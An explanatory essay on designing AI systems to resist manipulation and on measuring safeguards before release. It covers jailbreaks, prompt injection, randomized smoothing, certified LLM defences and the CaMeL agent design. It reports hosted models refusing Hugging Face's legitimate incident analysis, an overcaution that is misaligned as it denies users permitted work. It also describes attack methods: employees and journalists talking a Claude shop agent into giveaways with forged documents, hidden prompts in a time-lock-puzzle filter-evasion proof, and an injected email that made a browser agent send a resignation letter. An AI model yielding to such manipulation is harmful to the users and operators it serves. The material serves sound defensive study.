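# Designing AI systems to resist manipulation, and whether resistance to misuse can be shown before release

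## What resisting manipulation means, and what counts as showing it

An AI system resists manipulation if it keeps behaving as its developers intended when someone tries to make it behave otherwise. That person may be a user who wants help with a crime, a stranger who has planted instructions in a web page the system will read, or a programmer who has downloaded the model and wants to remove its restraints. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, build safeguards against all three. A safeguard is a technical measure that stops an AI system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Before each release, the developer has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Evidence for that judgement is harder to gather than for most products, because most of the people who will attack the system have not started yet.

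The demand is older than these systems. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the 2014 *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that society should want algorithms that take over human work to be transparent, predictable and "robust against manipulation", among other things. Their example was a machine-vision system that scans airline luggage for bombs. People trying to get a weapon on board will search for flaws in the system, and might find a shape that, placed next to a pistol, stops the scanner recognising the pistol. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote that this kind of robustness is "nearly the criterion" in information security. Papers in machine-learning journals at the time focused more on how algorithms scaled up on bigger computers.

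### Why an average error rate is not enough

Suppose an airport scanner misses one pistol in 10,000 in tests on ordinary bags. That figure is a good forecast for travellers who forgot they had a gun with them, but it is an average over bags that nobody packed to beat the scanner. Smugglers who have found a shape it misses will pack that shape every time, and the miss rate for them will be close to 100%. Because an opponent chooses the input, what counts is the worst case the opponent can find, however rarely it turns up by chance.

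Computer security researchers learned this lesson long ago. *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by Anderson and Needham on the short message exchanges that computers use to identify one another, describes a fraud against one of Britain's largest banks. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check it while the mainframe was busy overnight, but it did not tie the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine put someone else's account number on his own card and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN. Years of normal use by honest customers would never have exposed the flaw, because they had no reason to change the account numbers on their cards.

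In his 2001 foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier borrowed the paper's title image to distinguish reliable programs from secure ones. A reliable program has to survive random faults, which he called "Murphy's computer", while a secure one has to survive an intelligent adversary who wants it to fail repeatedly, in the worst way at the worst moment. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction for AI systems in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. They expect standard safety engineering, including testing, to drastically reduce the risk from an AI system's mistakes when there is no adversary. They handle misuse separately because the user is the adversary.

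### A shopkeeper that customers could talk round

The difference shows up even when nothing dangerous is at stake. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment *Project Vend*, a version of the company's model Claude ran a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, was an agent, meaning a model that can use software tools as well as answer questions. It looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

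The agent refused requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but employees talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. After one employee asked whether a 25% staff discount made sense when 99% of the customers were staff, the agent announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money. Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had left the model far too willing to grant whatever users asked. Presumably the company had also trained it extensively to refuse harmful requests but very little to refuse discounts, and the resistance did not carry over.

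Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that a later version of the agent did better. The company had moved to newer models, given the agent better records of its own costs and added a second AI agent as its "CEO". Discounts fell by about 80%, the number of free items halved, and weeks at a loss became rare. However, the CEO agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic had added no new defences against manipulation, and wrote that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remained wide.

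According to the company's account, employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals and had moved on to other tricks. Some of the 80% fall in discounts may therefore reflect their loss of interest, and the published figures can't separate that from any improvement in the agent's resistance to manipulation.

Both versions faced new opponents at the *Wall Street Journal*, where nearly 70 journalists tried them. According to Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, the older version gave away almost all its stock within days and ended at a loss of more than $1,000. One reporter had worn it down over more than 140 messages. The newer version, which had a second agent as its CEO, refused requests for price cuts for a while. Then the same reporter produced forged company documents, both agents accepted them, and everything was free again. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested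 that the long conversation had overfilled the model's working memory. Anthropic also told Stern that this model had fewer guardrails than the Claude it offers to the public, so the episode is weak evidence about the public product. It is better evidence about testing, because an agent that looked much improved against one set of opponents gave in to another set within weeks.

### Three routes of attack

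The first route for manipulation is the user. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent.

The second route is prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that the system reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a jailbreak by whose wishes the attacker defeats. In a jailbreak the user works against the developer, whereas in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user, whose private data may be leaked, files deleted, or emails sent to the wrong people. Closing the user's account is therefore a sensible response to attempted jailbreaks but not to prompt injection, where it punishes the victim and leaves the attacker unaffected.

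The third route is to change the model itself. Anyone can do this when the developer publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set by training) people can download, run and retrain. The attacker does not need clever wording, because further training can weaken or remove the model's tendency to refuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) compared the documentation of a range of open-weight models and found that it generally reported neither measures to resist such tampering nor tests of whether those measures work. Developers may have run tests without reporting them, but outsiders cannot assess unreported results.

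### Layers of defence

Developers use several safeguards at once, a strategy that security engineers call defence in depth. The first is refusal training, in which developers further train the model itself, after the main training run, to decline harmful requests. They also add classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that label inputs or outputs as allowed or blocked.

A further layer limits what the system can do even if an attacker persuades it. Anthropic never gave its AI shopkeeper access to a payment interface, so a human checked every purchase and nobody could empty a bank account directly by persuading the system in chat. Developers can also check accounts, reserving dangerous capabilities for vetted users or cutting off those who repeatedly set off alarms. They can monitor traffic for signs of abuse so that staff can respond, sometimes after the first harmful answer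 has gone out.

Lists of layers differ somewhat. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report by Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues, adds filtering dangerous material out of the training data. It also counts testing before release as a safeguard, because the results inform whether and how a developer releases a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, names model alignment (roughly, training the model to pursue the goals of its developers and users), sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment, so sandboxing also limits what the system can do.

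The case for using several layers of defense is partly arithmetic. If three layers each stopped nine attacks in ten, and their failures were unrelated, one attack in a thousand would get through all three. But an attacker makes the failures related by looking for one input that passes every layer. If the layers share a blind spot, perhaps because the developer trained them on similar examples, three may protect little better than one. The record so far fits this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have made progress in building systems with multiple effective layers, but attackers still succeed at a high rate and progress on worst-case robustness has been slow.

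Most of these layers also depend on the developer running the system. Somebody who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the classifiers, account checks and monitoring. Only the safeguards trained into the parameters come with the copy, and retraining can change them. The same *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "fundamental limitations" on how thoroughly anyone can safeguard or monitor open-weight models.

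### Misuse is not a property of the request alone

Harmful requests are not always easy to recognize, although the discussion so far has treated them as if they were. A pistol in hand luggage is nearly always contraband, but a question about how a piece of malware works might come from a criminal or from someone repairing the damage a criminal caused. Such knowledge and tools are dual use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses, so the requester's purpose can't be determined from the request alone.

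*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of open-weight models, describes a case from July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had compromised parts of its production systems. Its response team needed to analyze more than 17,000 recorded attacker events and first tried leading models on commercial services. The models refused because the requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, the same text the intruder had used and the team now needed to examine as evidence. Hugging Face attributed the refusals to safeguards that treated the material as part of an attack. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a model it ran on its own machines.

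Hugging Face recommended keeping the services' safeguards and having a vetted, self-hosted model ready for work that hosted models reject. This is reasonable for a technology company with its own hardware, but less useful to a hospital or a small firm in the same position.

Because of dual use, a measure of how well a system resists misuse means little without the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that its safeguards block. A system that refused every request would resist every jailbreak but be useless.

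Second, the claim has to specify an opponent. The British government's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore begin with the developer stating what the safeguards must prevent, preferably along with the threat actors it has in mind and the assumptions it is making. "Users must not be able to use the model for malicious cyberattacks" is a requirement that testers can work with once they know whether the users are teenagers or a well-funded criminal group. Filtering text is not enough to enforce this requirement, because whether a cyberattack is malicious depends on who is asking and whose computer is the target, and only account checks or some other source of context can supply that information.

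### Four kinds of evidence

A developer who states a requirement must also show that the system meets it. The evidence falls into four kinds, which support quite different claims.

A mathematical proof is the strongest kind of evidence, but also the narrowest. In this field, a guarantee is a proof that a defence holds against every attack in a precisely defined set, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. It doesn't cover attacks outside that set. A proof about small changes to an image, for example, offers no protection against a different image. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check how a system behaves, had seen little use in production systems.

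A measured failure rate is far more common. Testers attack the system and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which an attack works. Those two denominators can give very different impressions of the same system. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that would be about 7% per attempt, and at least one of fifty attempts would succeed 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from refusals and the system may refuse some requests whatever they try, so the calculation only illustrates why a per-attempt rate shouldn't be read as a measure of safety.

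Who the attacker is matters at least as much as the number of tries. Many published tests use a fixed list of known attacks, often ones that worked against earlier models. Such a list is easy to run and lets people compare systems, but a developer can train against those attacks, so a good score may show only that the system has learned the list. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and adjusts to it, as the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporter did when she turned to paperwork after persuasion stopped working. When Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences adaptively, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. A low failure rate on a fixed test is therefore almost no evidence of resistance, though a high one is still informative because a system that fails against old attacks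 will also fail against new ones.

Because determined attackers so often succeed in the end, some testers instead record the effort they needed, in hours of expert work or in money. This third kind of evidence usually comes from red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system, with permission, to find its failures. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks, which it describes as techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful request categories, in every system it has tested. Every developer would therefore get the same mark on a pass-or-fail test, but measuring effort reveals differences between systems. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak is rising for certain models and categories of request, and the government's announcement of the results, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that protection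 varies across companies.

Effort is a useful measure because it can be compared with the effort a real attacker could make. But a result of forty hours, for example, means only that one team with particular skills took that long. Another team may find the trick in two hours, and once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, the next user needs almost no effort. A red team that finds no way in also hasn't proved that none exists. Shah and colleagues point out that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer's own testers. They propose to compensate by giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately weakened version of them. How large the advantage should be is a matter of judgement.

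The fourth kind of evidence is a reasoned estimate of how much harm a successful attack would cause. The other kinds don't measure this harm, though it is presumably what the public cares about. The estimate must account for uplift, which is how much the AI system adds to what an attacker could do with other available tools. For example, a jailbreak that extracts the contents of a school chemistry book is a safeguard failure, but it doesn't increase the harm an attacker could do. Developers can present this estimate in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

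If a model lacks a dangerous capability altogether, the argument can be short, provided the capability tests are sound. If it has the capability, the argument depends on converting the red team's results into a level of risk. Shah and colleagues write that present methods can quantify how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The argued estimate therefore relies on the least direct measurement for the most important question, and a reader has to inspect each of its assumptions.

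Such measurements and estimates also go out of date because new jailbreaks appear after release. The AI Security Institute therefore asks developers to plan regular reassessments and to include the plan in their justification for believing that the safeguards will continue to meet the requirement. A company that hosts its own model can respond to a reassessment by retraining a classifier or temporarily withdrawing the model, but it cannot recall copies of any parameters it has published.

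## Randomized smoothing: a mathematical guarantee and its limits

Researchers have proved guarantees against manipulation mainly for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into fixed categories. In 2013 and 2014, groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy independently showed that a very small, carefully chosen change to an input could make a classifier give the wrong answer. Szegedy's group called such an input an adversarial example. A person sees no difference in the altered picture. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note that these changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance.

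Many researchers proposed defences, but stronger attacks defeated most of them. The most successful was adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. This makes the classifier harder to fool, but developers can report only that particular attacks failed. An exact check would determine whether any small change to a given picture could fool the classifier. For common kinds of network, this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in general, and by 2019 exact checks were feasible only for networks up to moderate size.

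### Voting on noisy copies

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids this difficulty by not analysing the network at all. Randomized smoothing, which other researchers had already proposed with weaker guarantees, adds a voting procedure to any existing classifier. It makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) to every brightness value in each copy. The original classifier labels each copy, and the new, "smoothed" classifier returns the most common label.

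The noise is much larger than the changes the procedure protects against. A small change by an attacker shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't swing many votes. Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how far the cloud can move before the winning label might lose:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- R is the certified radius: no change smaller than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. To measure a change, one squares the difference in each brightness value, adds up the squares and takes the square root.
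- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, which the developer chooses.
- pA is the probability that the original classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label.
- pB is the same probability for the runner-up.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations from the middle.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "dog" and 10% "cat". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. Brightness here runs from 0 to 1, whereas computers usually store it in steps from 0 to 255. A change of 0.64 could alter one value by 163 steps, 1,000 values by about five steps each, or every value in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels by less than half a step.

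The proof is based on the worst classifier that could have produced those votes. Of all the classifiers that label 90% of the original cloud "dog", the one that loses the most "dog" votes when the cloud moves has a flat boundary between the two labels, at right angles to the attacker's change. For that classifier, a change of 0.3 lowers the "dog" share from 90% to about 75%, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. For any other classifier with the same original votes, the share stays at least as high. The result is a guarantee because the argument doesn't depend on how the attacker found the change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius.

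In practice, nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network. The 2019 experiments estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and used a cautious lower bound, which left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large. This took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The procedure can also abstain when the vote is close without violating the guarantee, and an attacker can sometimes force it to abstain. For an airport scanner, abstaining is less serious than missing a pistol, but it is still a problem.

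The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. On a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. No other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet pictures. But noise destroys detail, and even without an attack, the classifier behind the 49% figure labelled only 67% of pictures correctly. The classifier behind the 12% figure needed more noise and labelled only 44% correctly.

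### Certified accuracy since 2019

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the 2019 formula unchanged, and progress has come mostly from better classifiers inside the procedure. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) used an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it, and trained the classifier on the cases where the removal went most wrong. The paper reported 74% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 and called its results a new state of the art. The test used only 100 ImageNet images, so chance alone could move that figure by about nine percentage points either way.

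Standard smoothing is still slow. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured about 120 seconds per ImageNet picture, on much newer hardware than in 2019. Their method takes about 11 seconds because it replaces most of the noisy runs with a formula that approximates their outcome. They prove that the approximation is close under certain conditions, but the certified radius includes no allowance for the remaining error, so I would trust its certificates less than those from the slow method.

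The main alternative is a Lipschitz network, in which no layer can amplify a change to its input. If the winning score leads the runner-up by 0.9, for example, no change smaller than 0.9 divided by the square root of 2, again about 0.64, can reverse their order. These networks give a certificate after a single run, with no sampling and no 0.1% chance of error. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them up to two billion parameters, but the restriction on every layer still greatly reduces accuracy. The model that performed best at a radius of 1 labelled only 41% of ImageNet pictures correctly even without an attack. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for changes measured in this way.

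| Work | Kind of certificate | Certified accuracy on ImageNet, radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Holds with high probability | 49% | 37% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Holds with high probability | 74% | 64% |
| Lin and colleagues | Rests on an approximation | 58% | 47% |
| Hu and colleagues | Holds with certainty | not reported | 22% |

### Why the guarantee transfers poorly to language

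A filter that labels prompts "harmful" or "safe" is also a classifier, but a guarantee that covers only a small radius is less useful for prompts than for pictures. An attacker who wants an altered picture to go unnoticed has to keep the change small, so a small radius covers the changes that matter most. A user trying to jailbreak a chatbot doesn't need to hide the change from anyone. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that the text an attacker adds can be longer than the harmful request itself.

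The distance between two texts is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Someone can completely reword a request without changing its meaning, while adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A radius wide enough to include every rewording of a dangerous question would also include many innocent questions. A developer could add noise to the lists of numbers that language models convert words into, but there is no reason to expect all rewordings of a request to lie within a fixed distance of it there either.

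Requests are also harder to label than the pictures in ImageNet, which people have sorted into categories that don't depend on who sends the picture. No formula defines "harmful", and whether a dual-use request is harmful depends on who is asking. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a filter confidently labels a dangerous request safe, a certificate guarantees that the filter will make the same mistake on every similar request.

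The design of language models also rules out some of the methods. Language models rely on attention, a mechanism that lets each word affect how much weight the model gives to the others. Because the input helps set its own weights, there is no fixed limit on how much an attention layer can amplify a change in the input. Researchers have built modified versions that do have a limit, but according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has used this approach to certify a transformer (the type of network behind language models) at radii comparable to those of older image networks. Smoothing avoids this obstacle because it uses only the model's outputs.

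### Certificates for language-model defences

Kumar and colleagues defended against a narrower attack than rewording, in which the attacker adds text to a harmful request. Their procedure, erase-and-check, deletes tokens (words or pieces of words) from a prompt and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has appended 20 tokens of nonsense to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the harmful request alone. So if the filter would flag that request by itself, the procedure is certain to block the prompt.

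The procedure had a certified accuracy of 92% on a standard set of harmful prompts with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% with a small classifier trained on prompts from the same collection. Certified accuracy here is the filter's accuracy on undisguised harmful prompts, so Kumar and colleagues could measure it without running any attacks. The result is therefore easy to check, but it depends heavily on the filter. A reworded request counts as a new prompt, and the certificate offers no protection if the filter misses it.

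The procedure labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end. Erasing more tokens extends the guarantee to longer attacks, but each extra check could raise a false alarm. The number of checks depends heavily on where the attacker may add text. For a prompt of 100 tokens, an attack of up to 20 tokens at the end requires 21 checks. If the attack may be a block anywhere in the prompt, it requires about 2,000. If the attacker may scatter the tokens, it requires more than 10²⁰, too many for any computer to complete.

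SmoothLLM, another early defence, is closer to the image method. It makes several copies of a prompt, alters random characters in each and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds in practice. In its tests of two kinds of attack, success rates fell exponentially as more characters changed, rather than dropping abruptly to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for attacks that survive, and derives a lower bound on the probability that the defence works. This certificate is more realistic, but the size of ε comes from attacks that researchers have already measured, whereas the 2019 theorem about images needed no such information about the attacker.

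Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, delete parts of the prompt at random instead of altering characters. Their guarantee covers any changes an attacker makes, as long as they affect no more than a certain number of the prompt's elements. To use made-up numbers, suppose a prompt has 100 elements and each copy keeps ten of them at random. If an attacker has changed five elements, about 58% of the copies contain none of the changes, so the attacker can't control a majority. If the attacker has changed 20, only about 10% of the copies are clean, and if the attacker has rewritten the whole prompt, none are.

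A model also has to make sense of prompts with most of the words missing, so Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-3 to do this. They report that the success rate of one family of automated attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters. The 1.2% was measured against particular attacks and is not part of the guarantee.

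The same caution applies to *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026). It contributes a theoretical analysis that developers can apply to any smoothing defence, and a defence that works on closed models because it needs no access to their parameters. The paper also reports that the defence is effective against adaptive attacks. This evidence is useful, but it comes from testing, and the proof doesn't extend to every adaptive attacker.

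### What a weaker filter cannot catch

Other researchers have tried to prove that certain defences must fail. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study a filter that screens each prompt before it reaches a more powerful, untrusted model. The filter has to let ordinary prompts through and run significantly faster than the model. The speed requirement is realistic, since a filter that used as much computation as the model would roughly double the computation needed for every answer. They prove that for some models, no such filter works, because an attacker can write harmful prompts that the filter can't distinguish from innocent ones.

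The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a fixed amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In one type, the solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two large primes. In a toy example with n = 77, the solver starts with 2 and has to square ten times to reach the answer, 16. The setter, who knows that 77 is 7 × 11, can use a standard theorem to replace the ten squarings with 2⁴, which is 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and billions of squarings, this shortcut saves far more work.

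In the construction, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer as the key and hides the result inside an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, recover the request and obey it. The filter doesn't have enough time, and without the answer it can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one. The attack assumes that the puzzle has no shortcut for outsiders. Cryptographers generally accept this for ordinary computers but haven't proved it, and a large quantum computer would break this version. Newer puzzles rest on a different problem that may withstand quantum computers.

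Ball and colleagues extend the result to models that share a secret key with the attacker or publish a key for attackers to use. In these cases, even a filter with far more computing power fails, under the weaker assumption that ordinary encryption is secure. Similar barriers apply to filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, and to filters that read the model's outputs, though for output filters only where harm is hard to recognise, as it might be in a complicated business plan. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

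The theorem proves that a model that solves hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds inside can exist mathematically, not that any chatbot on the market is one. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. In their example, a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, attackers stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw once regarded as a theoretical curiosity. That is a good reason not to call a filter complete, but it gives no estimate of how often a real filter fails. Attackers have not needed puzzles so far, since the AI Security Institute used more ordinary means to find universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

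*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI guardrails in an attempt to establish an even more general limit. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But a developer deciding whether to release a model already expects its guardrails to be imperfect and needs to know how much effort it takes to get past them.

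The impossibility results don't rule out every defence. A filter can still catch most harmful prompts, and the filters that AI companies deploy have measured failure rates rather than proofs. The theorem about faster filters doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, although Ball and colleagues ask why anyone who had such a filter and trusted it would still use the untrusted model. The theorem also doesn't rule out safeguards inside the model, such as training it to refuse or monitoring its internal workings, and Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from inside the model. Designers of AI agents can also prove something about the actions a system can take, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on recognising harmful words.

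## CaMeL: protecting an agent from injected instructions by design

An agent that sorts a user's email has to read messages from strangers, and one of those messages may contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox. A language model can't reliably distinguish that instruction from the user's own request, because it receives both in one sequence of tokens and uses all the tokens in the same way, to predict the next one.

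In SQL injection, a similar attack that is nearly 30 years old, someone types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs it. Parameterised queries fixed this by keeping the programmer's command separate from the contents of the field. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in December 2025 that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because they don't distinguish between instructions and data. In the article's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The model may treat that line as an instruction, even though it is part of the data the model was asked to score.

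Security engineers call a program a confused deputy if someone without authority can get it to use its own authority on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker can do anything the model's tools can do, and to restrict those tools. One simple rule is that a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an agent that reads strangers' email could do only what its owner would let a stranger do, which rules out much of what people want such an agent for.

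### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

Developers have mostly tried to teach models the missing distinction. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, ranks the text a model receives by privilege. The application developer's instructions come first, then the user's messages, then the model's own earlier outputs, and finally whatever its tools return, such as search results. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

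Most lower-ranked instructions are legitimate, so a model that ignored them all would be useless. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should speak Spanish if a customer asks it to. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they usually trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting.

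In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, this training improved defence against attempts to extract the developer's instructions by 63%. Robustness to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

Training of this kind is now common, and it has given attackers a new target. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to trust certain labels will give more weight to any text that carries them, so the software that attaches the labels has to apply them correctly. Researchers have used forged labels to make tool results look more privileged than they were. The ranking is still coarse. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), no earlier published method trains a model to distinguish more than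 three or four levels.

OpenAI has since automated the search for attacks that this training misses. Its Atlas browser includes an agent that clicks and types for the user, often on sites where the user is logged in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to attack this agent, so that the attacker learned from its own successes and failures. The attacker could test an attack in a simulator and revise it before committing to it. In the simulator it saw the agent's actions and also its private reasoning, which outside attackers don't see.

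The automated attacker got the agent to carry out harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and released the update to all Atlas users in December 2025.

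OpenAI published no attack success rate from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. The company wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and advised users to give the agent narrow instructions and keep it logged out of accounts it doesn't need. David C tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

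Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, objects to relying on trained defences at all. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he wrote that "in application security 99% is a failing grade".

### Two models and an interpreter

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but only a quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. The system stores the quarantined model's answers in named slots. The privileged model can refer to these slots without seeing their contents, for example to have a summary displayed to the user. This keeps injected instructions away from the model that can use tools.

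Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, found a gap in this design and proposed a way to close it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They called their system CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Their example, which Willison reproduces, is a user who asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's email address and the name of the document are both in a file of meeting notes. The privileged model can't read the notes, so it writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python, with steps like these:

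1. Find the notes of the last meeting.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the name of the document.
3. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
5. Send it to that address.

The program is complete before the agent opens the notes, so nothing written in them can add a sixth step, such as deleting a file. But an attacker who can edit the notes can still plant an instruction that makes the quarantined model return a different address in step 3. The agent then carries out the five steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker. Willison's original design has no defence against this.

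CaMeL adds an interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program and tracks every value. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, that record where a value came from and who may read it. Any value derived from another inherits its tags. The interpreter therefore treats the address as untrusted, because it came from the notes, which may contain an attacker's text. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. In Willison's account of a similar request, the agent may always read email but must ask before sending it to any address that isn't known and trusted. Under that policy, the interpreter would stop at step 5 and ask the user about the attacker's address.

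No language model takes part in this check, so an attacker can't use persuasive text to get past it. However, the check doesn't establish which address is really Bob's. If Bob is a new client whose real address isn't on the trusted list, the user gets the same question as in an attack. An attacker who changes the document's name instead of the address could also have the wrong file sent to Bob. A policy that checks only recipients would allow this, though one that also checks whether Bob may read that file might not.

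Dividing the work between two models can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model would then see the request but not the notes.

### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that some of them had built earlier. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes a first release with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases, using fairly simple attacks. The tasks involve office email and files, a bank account, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that a fixed program inspects the simulated workplace after each run to check, for example, whether money has moved. The scores therefore don't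 depend on grading by another language model.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in the first version of the CaMeL paper, from March 2025. In the revised version, from June 2025, it completed 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

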